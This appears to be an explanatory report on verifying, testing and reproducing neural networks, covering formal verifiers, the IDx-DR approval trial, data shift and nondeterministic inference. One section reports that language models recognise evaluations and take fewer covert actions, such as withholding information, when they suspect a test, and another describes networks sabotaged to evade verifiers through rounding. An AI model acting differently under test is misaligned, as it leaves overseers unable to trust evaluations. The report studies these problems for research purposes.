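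These tools are far from being able to verify language models. The largest language models with published weights have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and more than ten million times as many as the vision transformers. Most language models are also transformers, the kind of network on which α,β-CROWN had its lowest success rate.

Verifiers can handle a small network attached to a language model. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. One of these networks detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. To build the benchmark, researchers generated variations of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The property requires the network to give the right class everywhere in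 the box. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples to 662 of them. Even where the property holds, the proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which could place a new variation of the sentence outside the box.

### Nobody can write down "diseased retina"

Suppose a verifier proved an eye-scan network robust around each of 10,000 photographs from known patients. The next patient's photograph would almost certainly lie outside all 10,000 regions. If ε = 1/255, a second photograph of an eye already in the set almost certainly would too, because a slight movement of the camera changes many brightness values by more than one step. The proofs therefore do not establish what the network will output for either photograph.

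Robustness proofs may not even establish that the network is right about the known patients. If the network misses the disease in the original photograph, a valid proof shows that it also misses the disease in every slightly altered copy.

A specification of correctness would need a precondition that covers every photograph the network will process in use. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set, so researchers usually settle for small regions around the training examples. The postcondition is even harder to write, because it would have to define, in terms of pixels, when a retina is diseased or when a pedestrian is in view of a car's camera. A formula that did this would already be most of a conventional program for the task.

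ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because its inputs are quantities that engineers already use, so "directly ahead", for example, corresponds to a range of angles. But even the ACAS Xu properties are incomplete, because they rule out certain kinds of bad advice without defining the best advice for every situation.

Researchers have tried to make image properties more realistic. The MetaRoom benchmark replaces arbitrary pixel changes with movements of a camera in a room, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems. Camera movements are a more meaningful kind of change, but those in the benchmark are minute, with examples of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera routinely moves much further.

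Another approach uses one network to specify what another should do. In the cGAN benchmark, a network generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. This is much closer to correctness than robustness is, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems. But the proofs cover only pictures that the first network can generate. People can check whether these resemble real roads only by comparing them with real photographs.

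### The network that runs is not the one in the proof

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, with unlimited precision. Computers normally run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. A property proved for the ideal network can therefore fail when the network runs on a computer.

Rounding can cause errors even in sums of whole numbers. In the 32-bit format, which is common for neural networks, the next number it can represent after 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. A computer that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore loses the 1 and gets 0, while the more precise 64-bit format gives 1. The result also depends on the order of operations. In 64 bits, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Programmers cannot always control this order, because processors often add many numbers in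 parallel.

Szász and colleagues used these effects to hide malicious behaviour from verifiers. They added a neuron that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and connected it so that the network works normally if the neuron outputs 1 and gives wrong answers if it outputs 0. On test images, the altered network was 98.11% accurate in 64 bits and 0.11% accurate in 32 bits. They also built a version that fails in 64 bits instead. They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, each on a network that fails at a different precision from the verifier's, and every configuration missed the hidden behaviour.

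Szász and colleagues made three more networks whose behaviour depends on the order in which numbers are added. One of them, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch software, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed them in groups of ten. All the verifiers detected the problem in that network, but none detected it in the hardest of the three. However, the hardest network's malicious behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried.

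These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so they do not show that proofs about honestly trained networks often fail. Manino and colleagues offer some evidence that such proofs don't. They translated competition networks into ordinary C code and reran the known counterexamples, which still worked for all but two of 208 violated properties. This tested counterexamples, not proofs, but it suggests that rounding seldom changes the verdict. Sabotage still matters when a maker supplies both the network and the proof to a regulator or customer who wants the proof so as not to have to rely on the maker's word.

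Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the environment so that a network always performs its operations in the same known order, with the same precision and rounding. A verifier could then use that order to compute bounds that hold for the actual output, though they do not offer a verifier that does this. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for every possible order, and they suspect that finding the worst one is itself NP-hard.

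Verifiers also need to know exactly what calculation a network performs, but the standard file format, ONNX, often leaves this vague. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, said only that it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". The first version of VNN-LIB had no way to state which kind of numbers a property was about. In version 2.0, Roy and colleagues require users to declare this, so a reader can at least tell whether a property concerns 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

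Rounding had also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to a slightly different one. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the precondition exactly, and they computed the output themselves with a fixed version of the same software. If the output clearly violated the property, they accepted the counterexample and could penalise tools that had reported a proof. If it was within 0.0001 of doing so, they gave points to the tool that found it but did not penalise the others. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the organisers' own calculation also uses floating-point numbers.

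Tools that report a proof face less scrutiny because they do not have to supply it, and the organisers normally discover that a claim is false only if another tool finds a counterexample. This is a much weaker safeguard than a proof checker such as Lean. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although most of these answers came from one tool with a bug in its output. α,β-CROWN's only penalty was on SoundnessBench, a benchmark in which its own team had hidden counterexamples to catch faulty verifiers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

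### Verifying the code instead

Another response is to verify the code that runs. Manino and colleagues turned neural networks and their components into C programs and checked them with tools designed for conventional software. These tools can model floating-point numbers directly, so they can reveal errors that do not exist in the network's exact mathematical definition. For example, the function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.9374999 for a slightly larger x.

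Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 problems, most of which had answers they could establish independently, and allowed 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, the tools gave correct answers to 11% of the problems, wrong answers to 3%, and no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also reported 121 errors that did not exist. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help develop but ran without changes, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

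These tools mostly failed even on small networks. Two groups of problems from earlier rounds of the competition used networks with 64 to 512 neurons, and only CBMC solved any of them, 80 out of 331. Progress has also been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC improved to 231 correct answers but gave ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version fell back to 114 correct answers with none wrong.

For now, developers have to choose between tools that can handle some networks with millions of parameters but assume exact arithmetic, and tools that model floating-point arithmetic but struggle with a few hundred neurons. Manino and colleagues plan to combine the two by adapting linear bounds and branch-and-bound methods to floating-point code.

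## Testing accuracy before approval

No verifier can prove that an eye-scan network recognises disease, so the evidence must come from tests on patients. These tests can establish an upper bound on the network's error rate, but they cannot show that the rate is zero.

### What full accuracy would require

Someone who wanted to rule out every error by testing would have to try every possible input. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, a common format for networks that read handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with 256 possible brightness values each. That makes

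256⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸

different images. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10²⁷.

The tester would also need the right answer for every image. Nearly all of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images look like television static, so they have no correct digit. Requiring full accuracy therefore makes sense only for the images the network will receive in use, and nobody can list those in advance.

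Exhaustive testing is also impossible for most conventional software. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. But its programmers may be able to prove it correct, as the seL4 team did for a whole kernel.

Testers of both kinds of system therefore use samples, and a sample without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. A network that gets one image in 10,000 wrong will pass a test of 1,000 random images without an error about 90% of the time.

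### The rule of three

A test without errors does put an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose a system fails on a randomly chosen case with probability p, and the tester tries n independent cases. Then

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. To find the value of p at which a clean result has only a 5% chance, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and take logarithms:

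n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a failure rate above 3/n had less than a 5% chance of passing. Statisticians call this the rule of three and say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. They do not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate that low, because that chance also depends on how common bad systems are.

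| Failure rate to rule out | Testing without any failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases |
| 1 in a million cases | 3 million cases |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the number of cases needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700. For the eye-scan network, only patients who have the disease count towards sensitivity. If a tenth of patients have it, the tester must examine about 30,000 people to find 3,000 with the disease.

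The rule holds only if the test cases are independent and come from the operating conditions, the range of circumstances in which people will use the system. The answers that testers treat as correct must also be correct, and the system must not change after the test.

### Conventional software has the same limit

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from conventional software. Requirements of this kind for safety-critical systems prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). In the 1993 paper, they observed that developers of the most critical software do not usually show that they have met such targets, which are often near or beyond the limit of what is possible.

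Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA worked out how long a demonstration would take, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The formula above applies to software because inputs arrive unpredictably, which makes failures look random from outside, even though software does not wear out and a program either meets its specification or doesn't. They considered a flight-control program that reads new inputs ten times a second and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. This allows about three failures per 10¹⁵ inputs. A program that only just met the target would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

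Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on the same images are also unlikely to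 fail independently, so a majority vote among them is probably less reliable than this calculation suggests.

Testing takes less time for systems that receive few inputs and run quickly. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a program that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test could reach the same target in 1.3 years. An eye-scan network at a small clinic gets few inputs and needs only seconds for each, but, as Butler and Finelli point out, testers must also find out whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For eye scans, this means more patients and more hours from expert graders.

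Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Regulators have nevertheless approved software without such a number. *Design for Validation* quotes a British Civil Aviation Authority official who admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified. Anyone who rejects neural networks because testing cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would have to reject the A320's software for the same reason. But makers of aircraft software can also offer evidence from requirements, code reviews and sometimes proofs, most of which has no close equivalent for trained weights.

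### A real approval: the IDx-DR trial

Medical regulators usually set a far looser standard than 10⁻⁹. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous system that uses eye scans to detect diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild, including swelling in the centre of the retina. Several neural networks detect particular signs of disease, such as bleeding, and another trained component combines their outputs into a verdict.

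According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, the 900 participants joined at ten clinics across the US between January and July 2017. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinic employees who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected the pictures, the employees tried again, and after three failed attempts they widened the participant's pupils with eye drops.

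A professional photographer then took stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and made a scan that measures the retina's thickness. Three expert readers graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's result.

The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, so the organisers took steps to keep the company from influencing the result. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to it and to the results until the data were final. The organisers also fixed the software's cut-off score and the criteria for success in advance. Otherwise IDx could have tried many cut-offs afterwards and reported whichever happened to work best on these patients.

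Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a verdict from the software and a complete grading:

| | Software reported disease | Software reported no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease according to the readers | 173 | 25 |
| No disease according to the readers | 65 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 173/198 = 87.4%, and specificity was 556/621 = 89.5%. Partway through, the organisers began recruiting people with high blood sugar so that enough participants would have the disease. After a statistical correction for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, above the respective goals of 85% and 82.5%.

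The goals were less strict than they sound, because the formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The trial did so comfortably, but it did not establish that the true sensitivity exceeds 85%, since the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%.

The software detected all 16 participants with the most advanced form of the disease, in which new blood vessels grow on the retina. By the exact version of the rule of three, this result is compatible with missing up to 17% of such cases.

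Another 73 people completed the procedures but are not in the table. Forty of them had no complete grading from the readers, and under the worst-case assumption about them, sensitivity would fall to 80.7%. The software could not get usable pictures from the other 33, of whom ten had the disease.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision. The agency permitted the system for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. It also required a warning against using the software to look for other diseases. The warning was justified because the software flagged only five of the eleven participants who had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma.

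The FDA knew the system would miss about one case in eight, but considered this acceptable because the disease usually progresses slowly and repeated screening offers more chances to find it. Existing care also missed many cases. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, and the trial report cites three studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

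The trial did not follow its participants, so the approval did not certify that patients who use the system keep their sight. It also did not certify how likely a positive result is to be correct in a particular clinic, because that depends on how common the disease is there. In the trial, where about 24% of participants had the disease, 173 of 238 positive results (73%) were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 48% would be correct in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease.

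### When operating conditions change

Data shift is a difference between the data used to test a system and the data it processes in use. It affected IDx-DR even before approval. An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory study, ten percentage points more than IDx-DR detected in the clinics. The trial report attributes the drop partly to picture quality, since novices took the trial's photographs, and partly to the laboratory study's less representative patients.

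The difference was larger in a German diabetes hospital. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on the system's use with inpatients in 2020 and 2021. The system gave a result for 555 of 875 patients (63%), compared with 96% in the US trial. Staff could not obtain a full set of pictures for 92 patients, and the software rejected the pictures of another 228.

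Unlike staff in the US trial, the German hospital's staff used no eye drops and did not retake pictures that the software had rejected, because Hunfeld and colleagues wanted a routine that would work without an eye doctor present. In the US trial, nearly a quarter of participants had needed drops and more than a third had needed more than one attempt. The German staff also departed from the US procedure by using a second camera model for some patients, and it failed to produce a full set of pictures for 40% of them.

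These failures affected some patients more than others. Patients who got a verdict were 46 years old on average, while those whose pictures the software rejected were 61. Of 16 patients with known swelling in the left retina, half ended up without a full set of pictures. Failures also depended on the operator. The software rejected 47% of the pictures on a medical student's first day with the camera and none by the fourth day. When the student returned after a break of more than six months, it rejected 19%.

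When the software did produce a grade, it matched an ophthalmologist's examination in 54% of patients, was too severe in 41% and was too mild in 5%. This comparison is stricter than the US one because it used four grades of severity instead of two. Overestimates are the safer kind of error, as Hunfeld and colleagues note, but they still send people to specialists unnecessarily. The German results do not contradict the US trial, but they mean that a hospital can expect the trial's figures only if it uses the same camera and procedure on similar patients.

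Data shift also affects conventional software, for example when self-employed people start using a tax calculator that its developers tested only on employees' returns. The developers can look up the tax rules for self-employed people and check whether the code contains them. With a neural network, they usually have to collect new examples and measure its accuracy again.

### Wrong labels and later versions

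Errors in the labels, the answers that testers treat as correct, can make a system look better or worse than it is. In the IDx-DR trial, thickness scans showed swelling in the centre of the retina in 19 participants, but the expert readers found it in the photographs of only six. The software flagged 16 of the 19. A tester who relied on the photographs alone might count some of the software's correct warnings as false alarms.

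Labels can also hide errors. In the earlier laboratory study, the experts graded the same flat photographs that the software analysed. If a photograph showed no trace of the swelling, both could miss it, and the software's wrong answer would count as correct.

Label errors also limit how low an error rate anyone can measure. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect network will appear to make errors on 1% of cases, and testing it on 3 million cases instead of 3,000 would not correct this.

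Even a sound test applies only to the version tested. Butler and Finelli treat a repaired program as a new program, because the repair may have changed how often it fails. Retraining a network usually changes more than a repair does. A programmer who corrects one tax rule can often tell which returns the change will affect, but retraining can alter every weight. The retrained network may do better on most images but worse on some that it used to classify correctly.

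The FDA required IDx to follow a protocol that specifies which changes need a new submission. According to Innolitics, IDx supplied no new clinical data for an update that the agency cleared in 2021. IDx relied on software checks and on a study of whether untrained operators could still take good pictures with the new user interface. That is reasonable for interface changes, but a retrained diagnostic network would need another test on patients.

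### Medical AI after release

There is little evidence on how approved devices perform in use. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, half of these within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one.

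Other differences between the devices explain part of this result, so it is weaker evidence for clinical testing than it looks. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of pure software. After adjusting for such factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty around both estimates is much larger than the difference between them. Recalls are also a crude measure of accuracy. The most common problem among the recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected, and a device that misses disease without anyone noticing may never be recalled.

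Studies that measure benefits to patients are rarer still. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, and linked 34 devices to registered trials. Only three of those trials mainly measured outcomes such as survival, serious illness or quality of life, while most measured diagnostic accuracy. The count is probably too low, because the search for registrations relied on links in the FDA's summaries, but such trials would still be rare if the true number were many times higher.

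Abulibdeh and colleagues also describe the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction tool that more than half of US hospitals used. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Hospitals discover failures this large only if someone compares the tool's alerts with patients' outcomes.

### High averages can hide unreliable answers

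An average score also does not show how a system's errors are distributed. A conventional program that gets a tax return wrong normally gets it wrong every time, so a tester can find the cause and fix it. But a language model may answer a question correctly three times and fail on the fourth, or fail when somebody rewords it slightly.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, these five averaged 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

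Some drop is unavoidable. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). But the chance of getting a whole series right is what matters to someone who plans to let a model handle a long run of routine tasks unsupervised. The models were able to answer the questions. Given several chances, the best five succeeded on every group.

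Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, chose the questions to expose weaknesses. They kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The scores therefore don't estimate how often these models fail in everyday use. An approval test should use a fair sample of the operating conditions. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. This is a reason for developers who want to use such a model on medical images to repeat each test case, with small variations, instead of scoring it once.

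### Systems that behave differently under test

Every calculation in this section assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

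More laboratory tests would not have exposed the fraud, because the cars would have passed them all. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The software was conventional, so this problem is not unique to neural networks.

Language models have learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write their test detection deliberately. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human comparison group reached 92%. The *International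 AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that models do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied covert actions by models, such as withholding information from a user. The models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test, and more when the researchers removed such remarks.

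For a model like this, 3,000 test cases without a covert action would show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 in tests, but would set no upper limit on the rate in ordinary use. Testers can make their cases more realistic or measure behavior during normal operation, as the researchers in West Virginia did. An investigator with the Volkswagen code could also look for the instructions that detected the test, but a language model consists of weights and has no such instructions to find.

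## Reproducing a network's results

When a hospital asks why its software missed a case, an engineer usually has to make the software miss that case again before looking for the cause. A regulator who doubts a developer's published score needs to measure the score again. People call both of these reproducibility, along with at least two other things:

| What someone repeats | Example for the eye-scan network |
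|---|---|
| One output | A clinic runs the same image file through the same network again |
| A training run | An auditor repeats the training with the original images and code and gets the same weights |
| A measured score | Another team runs the network on the maker's test images and gets the same sensitivity |
| A finding | Another hospital gets a similar sensitivity on its own patients |

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results somebody has checked. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, repeatability means researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means an independent group can get the same result with the original authors' code and data. Replicability means an independent group can get the same result with materials it developed itself.

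ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains. ACM did so because a standards organisation recommended following the usage of other sciences, according to a note on the old version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*. A 2019 badge for "replicated" results therefore means the same as a 2021 badge for "reproduced" results.

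AI engineers often use the words in yet another way. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible only if it also gives exactly the same result on different kinds of hardware.

### Why one prompt gets different answers

A language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software turns these scores z into probabilities and draws one token at random:

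P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is a setting called temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. Users who want varied but repeatable answers can fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws.

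A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where in theory the answer should always be the same. This happens because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Szász and colleagues used this effect for sabotage. Without sabotage, something else has to change the order of the calculations. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that, when a language model answers a prompt, the order does not depend on which of the many simultaneous calculations on a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first, as many engineers believe. A GPU that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

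The batch does change, because a server processes several users' requests together, and how many depends on how busy it is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a GPU has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one user. If there are no other requests, the GPU splits the work between two processors and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If there are three other requests, each processor handles whole requests and adds the numbers in sequence, ((a + b) + c) + d.

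Suppose the computer keeps only three significant digits and the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Splitting the work into two pairs gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Adding in sequence gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding.

Real differences are much smaller, but they matter when two tokens have almost the same score. A different batch can then change which token scores higher. Since the model generates each token from the ones before it, the rest of the output can change too. An eye-scan network's result can also change if its score is so close to the cut-off that rounding moves it to the other side.

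Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Both are correct, but the batch can also change answers that matter. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs can also change a model's answers. The effect is especially large in reasoning models because they write a long chain of thought before they answer, so an early difference has more text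 in which to grow. Zhao and colleagues cite a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst scores when researchers repeated supposedly deterministic tests on commercial models. A developer who publishes only the best run could therefore mislead customers without falsifying any results.

### What repeatable answers cost

Xin and colleagues define the goal precisely. In slightly simplified form, they write a model's output as

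y = F(x, s; M, D; B),

where x is the prompt, s is the seed, M is the model, D is the hardware, software and settings, and B is everything that depends on the other requests. The output is batch-invariant if changing B never changes y.

Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting three operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new operations. Improving one of the operations reduced this to 42 seconds. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, adopted the method. LMSYS announced SGLang's version the same month in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

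The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant operations cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where one user's request for a repeatable answer slowed the whole batch by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why people had mostly used these modes for debugging and verification.

Engineers found much faster ways to make answers repeatable during 2026. Zhao and colleagues kept most of the fast operations but always ran them on batches of the same size when generating text, filling empty places with dummy entries. In their example, one step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant operations and 32.6 with their method. In November, Xin and colleagues cut the extra time per token to between 4% and 17% by fixing only the choices of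 operation that depend on the batch. In the same tests, the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as normal. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built a large model with batch-invariant operations throughout and lost very little speed.

AI companies have their own reasons to pay for reproducibility. Much of a language model's training now consists of having it produce answers and rewarding the good ones. If the software that generates the answers rounds numbers differently from the software that adjusts the weights, training can collapse. This happened in experiments by Thinking Machines Lab and by Xin and colleagues, and making the two programs agree exactly prevented it.

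The built-in modes don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four configurations of them on two models. Three of the four passed every comparison on Llama 3.1, but all four failed some comparisons of every type on Gemma 3. One of vLLM's configurations gave identical scores in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, but in none of the 90 in which the server split the prompt into pieces of different sizes.

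Qin and colleagues then wrote their own server software and proved, with a mechanically checked proof, that batches, pieces and stored intermediate results cannot affect a model's scores. The software passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, although it was slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang. The proof assumes that the GPU compiler is correct, much as the seL4 proof did for its compiler. It applies to networks with billions of parameters, far more than the verifiers in the annual competition can handle, because it concerns the order of the arithmetic and does not depend on the values of the weights.

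Batch invariance does not guarantee the same answer on another type of GPU or after a software update. It is also less developed outside language models. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes the same batch problem in text-to-image models and reports no known fix that has been evaluated for them.

### Repeating a training run

Training is harder to repeat exactly because every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) lists what determines the final weights, including the data and code, the developer's settings, the random numbers drawn during training, every layer of software down to the compiler, and the GPUs and the connections between them.

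Fixing the random seed does not make training exactly reproducible. The experiments in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) all used fixed seeds, but reruns of the same configuration still differed by up to about 0.02 nats in the language model's prediction error. That difference is small, but in less stable runs, rounding could determine whether training stalled.

Developers can make training deterministic on one type of machine if they accept slower training. According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly do this as standard practice because it helps them find out why a run went wrong. FlashAttention-3, a widely used component, helps calculate the corrections to the weights. Its deterministic mode can reduce the speed of that calculation, which is only one part of training, by up to 37.9%. *DASH* presents a way to schedule the calculation that makes it up to 1.28 times as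 fast.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did something harder by training a language model, OPEN-1B, so that outsiders can check the training on ordinary computers of different makes. They had to remove every choice that varies between machines, including the order of additions. Some processors calculate a × b + c with one rounding at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 with one rounding and 0 with two. Different processors also treat numbers very close to zero differently and produce different random numbers from the same seed. The order of the training data also normally depends on how many GPUs share the work.

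OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters. Training it took 29.5 days on six machines with eight GPUs each, about five times as long as it would have taken with optimised standard software. Partly because of this, Donaghy and colleagues trained it on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model, and OPEN-1B does worse on benchmarks.

Repeating the whole run on one ordinary computer is not feasible, so the audit relies on many people. Gensyn published the training data, regular copies of the weights, and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) for every step. Anyone can rerun a single step and check the result against the published hash, and enough volunteers could cover the whole run. A match shows that the developer used the declared data at that step and did not secretly add anything, for example to plant a backdoor. Less exact checks could miss a backdoor because an attacker needs only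 a few training examples to create one. The largest language models have hundreds of times as many parameters as OPEN-1B, so training them five times more slowly would be extremely expensive. Their developers would also have to disclose the training data, which most refuse to do.

### Conventional software is easier to rebuild

Users of conventional software also have to trust a process they cannot see, the translation of source code into the machine code they usually receive. If an attacker has tampered with the computer that did the translation, reading the source will not reveal it. The remedy is to let other people repeat the translation. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit.

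In May 2026 the developers of Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, started blocking new packages that cannot be reproduced and updates that make an existing package irreproducible (Debian, *bits from the release team*, 2026). Gevers (2026) added in *Re: bits from the release team* that there would be exceptions.

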